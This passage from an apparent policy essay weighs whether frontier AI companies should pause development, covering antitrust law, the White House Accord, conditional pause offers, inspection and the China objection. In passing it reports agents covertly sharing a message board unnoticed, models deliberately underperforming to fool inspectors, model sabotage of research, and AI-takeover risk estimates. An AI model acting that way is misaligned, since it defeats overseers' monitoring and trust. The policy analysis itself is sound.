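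More testing may not close this gap. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed the July letter as Xerxes wrote that "we can test whether an AI behaves well" but cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. If so, a company that waits for evidence of danger may find that evidence too late, and a company that must first prove safety may have to stop for a very long time. MIRI would be content with a long stop, but most supporters of evidence-based pauses probably would not. This is one reason those supporters need to say whether they want companies to stop when evidence of danger appears or until safety is proven.

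The company running the tests also has an interest in the result. According to GovAI, Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage Felstead discusses, that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical skill to make the decision instead. A company can also change the rule before it takes effect, as Anthropic did in February.

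Commercial pressure can also determine how long a pause lasts. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to look the most careful about safety without slowing down so much that customers left for a more capable product. If that is their limit, they will resume training when customers lose patience, whether or not the evidence has improved.

The evidence so far includes OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra and Pachocki's warning about scaling at maximum speed. Sanders thinks such evidence already meets the companies' conditions for stopping. Felstead suggests that if capabilities keep accelerating, the responsible choice for frontier developers may be to stop, investigate and let alignment research catch up, though he thinks one lab stopping alone would accomplish little. An advocate who prefers to wait for evidence should be able to explain why this evidence is not enough and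 what evidence would be sufficient.

### How far Mowshowitz moved

Mowshowitz changed his position as he learned more. After the attack on Hugging Face, he wrote that OpenAI in particular might need to "halt and catch fire" to solve severe alignment problems, and that Anthropic and others should check whether they did too. By August he knew that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that it had noticed this only after the attack.

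In the August post, thezvi thought it plausible that AI was becoming so dangerous that a company would do better to pause even without coordination, and that its pause would then make coordination far easier. At some point, he wrote, "you cannot afford to continue" outweighs "you cannot afford to stop". He did not think that point had come, so he did not quite agree with Irving or call for a full pause. But he was close to Irving's view about OpenAI at least, since he would not have been willing to help the company resume capabilities work without much stronger assurances than it had given in public.

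He distinguished between developing models and releasing them. He did not object to OpenAI releasing GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had already built, as long as the message board had not been active during any of its training. Someone worried mainly about misuse by customers might have objected to releasing models rather than developing them.

He set no threshold for a full pause, but his reasons suggest what would bring him closer to supporting one. His strongest concerns were about OpenAI, so signs of equally poor supervision at Anthropic or Google would make the problem look general. Proof that a company had fully automated its research would probably matter even more, because he thinks humanity is "probably toast" if progress accelerates as Hammond describes. Independent confirmation that OpenAI had fixed its weaknesses would make him less likely to support a pause, but METR and Redwood had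 not verified all the fixes when OpenAI resumed training in October.

### Mutual and unilateral pauses

Irving aside, most of these advocates want a pause that binds more than one company, and they often complain that opponents ignore this. The blogger Scott Alexander dramatises the complaint in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. A supporter proposes that the United States and China negotiate a transparent, enforceable pause, and an opponent replies that China will win if America pauses unilaterally. The supporter explains that this isn't the proposal and suggests better objections, such as that China might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat, or that the world might lose much of what AI could offer. The opponent ignores these and keeps denouncing a unilateral pause.

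Alexander's complaint is fair when someone has proposed an agreement. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, writing that the aim is not for one country to "unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind". He also quotes David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests for a pause, who wants company leaders to agree to pause, then the United States and China, and finally the whole world. Sacks sounded much like Alexander's opponent when he told CBS News that China would race ahead "if we just pause all development", two days after Amodei had proposed agreements with authoritarian states. But Sacks had also written that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. That is a real objection to a mutual pause, and Alexander's supporter says he would be glad to debate it.

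Alexander overstates his case when he writes that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and that anyone who disagrees should name someone who does. He quotes PauseAI's statement that it is primarily asking for an international pause enforced by a treaty, but the group's 2024 proposal also urges individual countries to start pausing without a treaty. By August 2026, Irving thought it rational for a single lab to stop, and Sanders had asked three American companies to pause without waiting for China.

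Competition with China is also a poor objection to one company's pause. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI and Google carried on, the United States would still have two of the strongest AI developers in the world, and Anthropic's customers could switch to other American products. A better question for critics worried about the race is whether OpenAI and Google are as careful as Anthropic.

Pause supporters can make the opposite mistake. Smith and Sacks were both talking about what a company can do by itself. An advocate who responds by explaining how a treaty would work changes the subject, as Alexander's opponent does, and leaves unanswered whether Anthropic should train its next model.

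## What would let the companies stop together?

Anthropic could decide on its own not to train its next model, but it can't decide that for OpenAI or Google. Executives who want a joint slowdown say they need legal protection for an agreement, a way to check that everyone is keeping to it, and some way to handle competition from China. How much of this they need depends on how many companies have to stop and for how long.

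### Would a joint pause break the law?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are the standard example, and a joint pause is on its face an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead (2026) concludes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic's lawyers might be right to advise against a joint pause.

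The antitrust risk of a joint pause depends on how it is designed. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who pause development of similar models until the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, because this part of the Sherman Act covers only agreements. A contract to pause would carry a high risk. As a compromise, each company could hire the same auditor to run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still cut another company's output.

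A pause will hold only if it has firm commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties. But a plaintiff would use those same features to prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Judges might be more lenient with AI companies, since most victims of a catastrophe would never have bought anything from them. But if they weren't, the companies could owe triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

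A joint slowdown carries real legal risk, but most other cooperation on safety does not. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) describes several forms that are easier to defend, including testing each other's models and sharing accident reports. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, though it covered only models they had already released. A 2015 law exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, so they could probably share technical details of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Another law protects joint research from automatic (per se) illegality and from triple damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output.

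The companies have also cooperated when their own products were at stake. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* cites an April Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese developers from copying their models. The Justice Department's antitrust chief would not comment on that case, but said he was open to "creative solutions". Blocking copycats is legally safer than a pause because it doesn't limit anyone's output, but uncertainty about antitrust law evidently doesn't prevent rivals from working together when they want to.

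They could also try to reduce the uncertainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in 2026 they opened an inquiry into whether to replace it. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, asked the agencies to presume that AI collaborations limited to work such as research and testing are good for competition. That presumption would help with joint testing but not with a joint pause. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which officials explain how they would apply the law to a specific plan. The department might refuse to approve a pause, but an executive who blames antitrust law for the lack of one should be able to say whether the company has requested a review.

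### Sacks's cartel and Hammond's consortium

Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel", in the post that Townhall reprinted. His suspicion is reasonable, because cartels usually restrict output to charge more. If AI companies stopped training new models but kept competing to sell their existing ones, customers would lose only the improvements that new models would have brought. If the companies also discussed prices, or kept a smaller rival from catching up, customers could lose much more. Any exemption should therefore cover only agreements to halt specified work, not agreements about prices, sales or entry to the market.

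The policy analyst Samuel Hammond has proposed something like this in a passage thezvi quotes. He wants an industry consortium with narrow antitrust exemptions, modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Its members would share safety practices, fund an independent non-profit to test models and monitor their use inside the companies, and enforce a procedure for coordinated delays.

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Parts of it let the president compel companies to accept contracts, and even to "allocate materials, services, and facilities", as Lawfare explains. Section 708 instead covers voluntary agreements that would otherwise probably violate antitrust law, and it works roughly like this:

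1. The president, or an official acting for the president, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness, and invites companies to draw up an agreement.
2. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary.
3. The attorney general consults the FTC and finds that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose.
4. If someone later sues a member under federal or state antitrust law, the member can defend itself by proving that it was following the agreement.

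The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it, and the defence does not cover side deals.

This answers much of Sacks's objection, because officials would supervise the companies and have to reject any restriction broader than the danger required. But only the president can start the process, and in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails. Section 708 also cannot force an unwilling company to join, and Zuckerberg has rejected a coordinated slowdown. Congress could solve both problems by requiring every developer to stop at a given threshold, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but sees no sign that it is coming soon.

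### What the White House Accord requires

The administration's own response was milder. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to:

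- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them as well;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all this and see that problems are fixed.

The accord is voluntary and does not require any company to slow down, stop at a threshold or match a rival's pause. It also sets up no common auditor or single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is close to what Zuckerberg had been arguing.

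The accord could still help with a joint slowdown, because Google, Meta and xAI have now accepted outside assessment in principle, as Anthropic and OpenAI had already done. The signers also agreed to meet to set safety standards, but Trump's signature does not protect them if they use those meetings to agree on slower training schedules. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and held that tacit approval from government officials would not have given them immunity.

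### An offer that takes effect only if rivals accept

The companies could get most of the way to a joint pause by publishing conditional commitments. OpenAI, for example, might publish one with these terms:

1. **What stops.** OpenAI will start no training run above a stated size.
2. **The trigger.** The halt begins seven days after Anthropic and Google publish the same promise.
3. **The end date.** It lasts 90 days, and ends early if an evaluator finds that one of the three has broken it.
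4. **The check.** Outside evaluators at each company report every week whether it has kept its promise.

OpenAI would not have to stop first. If nobody accepted, it would keep training and lose nothing in the race, so the main objection to a unilateral pause doesn't apply to an offer like this. Such an offer could work in an assurance game, and even in a prisoner's dilemma if cheating were detected quickly enough.

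The choice of trigger can decide whether anyone stops. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI will each stop only if the other and Google do, and Google will stop only if Meta does too. If Meta refuses, nobody stops. If Anthropic and OpenAI had required only each other, both would have stopped, and on September's figures the frontier might have stood still for the whole 90 days.

A company can write and publish such an offer, let evaluators in and stop training without any government's help, but the offer carries some legal risk. "We will halt if you do" comes close to an invitation to make an agreement. In 2006 the FTC charged Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, with inviting its only competitor to collude when it described its pricing plans on a call with analysts. A cautious lawyer would want a business review before the company made the offer. It would probably be safer for the company to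 halt for a month without conditions, since that asks rivals for no promise, and then decide each month whether to extend the halt after looking at what they had done. The company would risk losing a month's progress.

No leading company has published an offer this specific. Anthropic came closest in June, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did, but it did not say which companies had to join, what work would stop or for how long. OpenAI's charter contains an older promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Its suggested trigger is a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. Felstead notes that OpenAI has not said what kind of project would qualify, so a rival could hardly rely on the promise.

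Antitrust law explains some of this reluctance. The companies also disagree about whether a pause is desirable. Amodei now rejects a full pause and might not want rivals to accept if one were offered. Timing is another obstacle, because a company that has just finished training a model would find a 90-day halt much easier than one about to begin. A company that is behind may also refuse a pause that would keep it there.

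A smaller commitment would avoid some of these problems. Huamani reports that Musk has proposed giving competitors "a week or two" to review each new model before its release. The leading companies could try this without agreeing that AI is moving too fast, and it would show whether they could keep a modest promise to one another.

### What inspectors would have to see

Someone checking a pause would need to know whether a company was training a frontier model, how it was using the rest of its computing power, and whether it was using its existing models to develop the next one.

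Amodei wants embedded evaluators to have offices, access badges and company laptops. They could question the staff and, with access to the right records, read internal messages and see which jobs were running on the company's chips. A large training run would be hard to hide from a competent evaluator on site because it occupies so many chips for weeks. If a company claimed that 70% of its chips were serving customers, but its sales records and server logs accounted for only 50%, it would have to explain what the other 20% were doing.

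A company could cheat in less obvious ways, several of which appear in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It could generate a large stock of training data before the halt and use it afterwards. It could pay another company to produce data or run reinforcement-learning exercises and hand over the results. It could also make its models do badly on tests of AI research so that inspectors underestimate its progress. The AI Futures Project suggests banning companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data during the slowdown. Inspectors could expose deliberate underperformance by giving a model extra training on research tasks and seeing whether hidden abilities emerge. If the penalties were severe enough, interviews with whistleblowers might be sufficient to check how a company used its chips.

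Internal use is the hardest to judge. Anthropic's experimental 14-day rule, for example, requires someone to decide whether a model is helping with research that would make future models more capable. Designing a new training method clearly counts and fixing a bug in a customer's program doesn't, but much of the work at an AI company falls somewhere between. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make this distinction with practice. That is plausible, but auditors with access could still miss things. OpenAI had complete access to its own systems and still took months to discover that its agents were using a shared message board.

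How often inspectors report also matters. At the frontier's recent pace, a company that cheated for a week would gain about 0.3 points on Epoch's index, which is too little to tempt most executives. If inspectors reported only every three months, a company that cheated could gain 3.5 points, more than four times the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in September. The rivals would also have to trust the inspectors, and Sacks already disputes METR's independence.

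### Four ways to slow American development

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its proposals about a week after the employees' July letter. It assumes that the federal government would enforce them.

| Option | Example of the rule | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | All computing power goes to serving customers | Whether any chips are used for development |
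| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | How the company divides its chips, and whether it publishes the safety work |
| Older models for AI research | Only models at least nine months old may help | What work the newer models do |
| Limit on risk | No more than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month | The evidence in the company's safety case |

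The halt is a stopgap until the government adopts either the minimum shares or the rule about older models. The government would eventually move to a limit on risk.

With minimum shares of 70% and 25%, a company would have only 5% of its computing power left for making its models more capable. It could get around this limit by labeling ordinary research as safety research, since outsiders often cannot tell the two apart. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the safety work, including most of the code. A company that misused its safety share would then be funding research that its competitors could use for free. Companies might respond by keeping their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it once the rules work.

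The nine-month rule is a stricter version of Anthropic's, with a waiting period nearly 20 times as long. It should appeal to people who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development, because if they are right, the rule will cause little delay.

A limit on risk would reward a company for making its work safer as well as for slowing down. Companies would have to convince outside assessors with a safety case, and a strong one could let them move faster. If a company caught a model sabotaging its research, for example, the assessors might require the company to withdraw that model before continuing. thezvi finds this option the most interesting but the hardest to carry out.

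The proposed limit is alarmingly high. In the group's example, developing AI at full speed from the point where it automates all coding carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Safety cases reduce this to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. Three companies each running a 1% risk a month would reach 40% in about 17 months. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group is highly uncertain about its numbers, and assessors' estimates could easily differ by more than the limit itself. Officials could also use these subjective estimates to punish a company they disliked, whereas a minimum share of computing power is the same for everyone.

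The AI Futures Project believes the government could require a slowdown today with almost no preparation. A commenter on its post objected that no existing statute mentions training runs, capability limits or how companies divide their computing power, and that passing a new one would take too long. The group also thinks companies could adopt some of its proposals by agreement. A single company could publish more safety research or keep its newest models out of AI research for longer without anyone else's consent.

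IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a conditional slowdown. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research could become dangerous and set a threshold for each. Once research passed a threshold, companies would have an incentive to move people and chips into safety work or into applying the AI they already have. People who think a slowdown is premature could support this plan if they can agree on the thresholds in advance.

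### The China objection

If every American developer paused, Chinese developers could still carry on. Once they overtook the American companies, the most capable models would belong to companies that had never joined the agreement and that American inspectors could not visit. The United States would have given up its lead, and the world would be no safer if the Chinese developers were less careful. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on November 20 that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

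The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could use some of its lead to work on safety, because a lead has no value unless it is used. It puts the lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and research. This implies that Chinese developers would slow to between a third and two-thirds of their normal speed. If they did not slow at all, they would catch up in four to eight months. American companies could resume at full speed if China came close, but they would have to decide before the lead was gone because restarting large training projects would take time.

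Racing might not protect the lead either. American companies cannot yet keep their models safe from a determined foreign government, so China might steal a powerful model soon after an American company trained it. If the companies slowed down and used the time to improve security, the United States could end up with a larger lead when it mattered most. This is the best reply to the China objection because it appeals even to someone who cares only about winning. But it supports a pause only if the companies use it to improve security.

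Slowing down uses up a lead over competitors, and members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to slow down sharply now. They all favour a sharp slowdown by the time AI can replace human programmers, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They think American companies acting without China could gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

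China might want such an agreement. The supporter of a pause in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* argues that China has more reason to stop than the United States because it is losing the race. But a country that is behind may refuse an agreement that preserves its rival's lead, or hope to catch up while its rival stops. Each government would need to check the other's data centres, including undeclared ones. Embedded evaluators would not be enough against a state that can tamper with equipment, so the AI Futures Project wants better hardware for monitoring chips. It also warns that an agreement could leave both sides with many unused chips, which would allow a very fast race if the agreement collapsed.

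### What the US–China dialogue has produced

In September the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing called it AI. Before the leaders met again in November, Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

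Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would also cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

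None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and in Shenzhen Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The incident channel could still be useful, because governments that share evidence of dangerous failures may later agree on what should trigger a pause. But as of the end of November, a company waiting for a US–China agreement before slowing down would have had no reason to expect one soon.

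### What a company could do tomorrow

The companies' requests are preconditions for some kinds of slowdown but not for others.

| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Delay a training run or keep new models out of AI research | The company alone |
| Give evaluators access to computing records | The company alone |
| Publish safety research and evidence of danger | The company alone |
| Ask the Justice Department to review a plan for a pause | The company alone |
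| Publish a conditional offer | The company alone, with some legal risk |
| Hold the American frontier still for several months | At least the two leading companies |
| Sign a binding pause with rivals | Several companies, probably with legal protection |
| Force unwilling companies to stop | Congress or the states |
| Hold the world's frontier still for more than about a year | The United States and China |

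Executives need what is in the lower half of the table only if they want to slow the whole industry, and most of the steps in the upper half would make this easier to arrange. For example, evaluators who already know a company's systems could check a joint pause sooner, and a published offer would show which rivals were refusing and why.

Altman has said that companies don't need to wait for an antitrust exemption. If he meant that to cover a joint slowdown, OpenAI could publish the terms on which it would stop.
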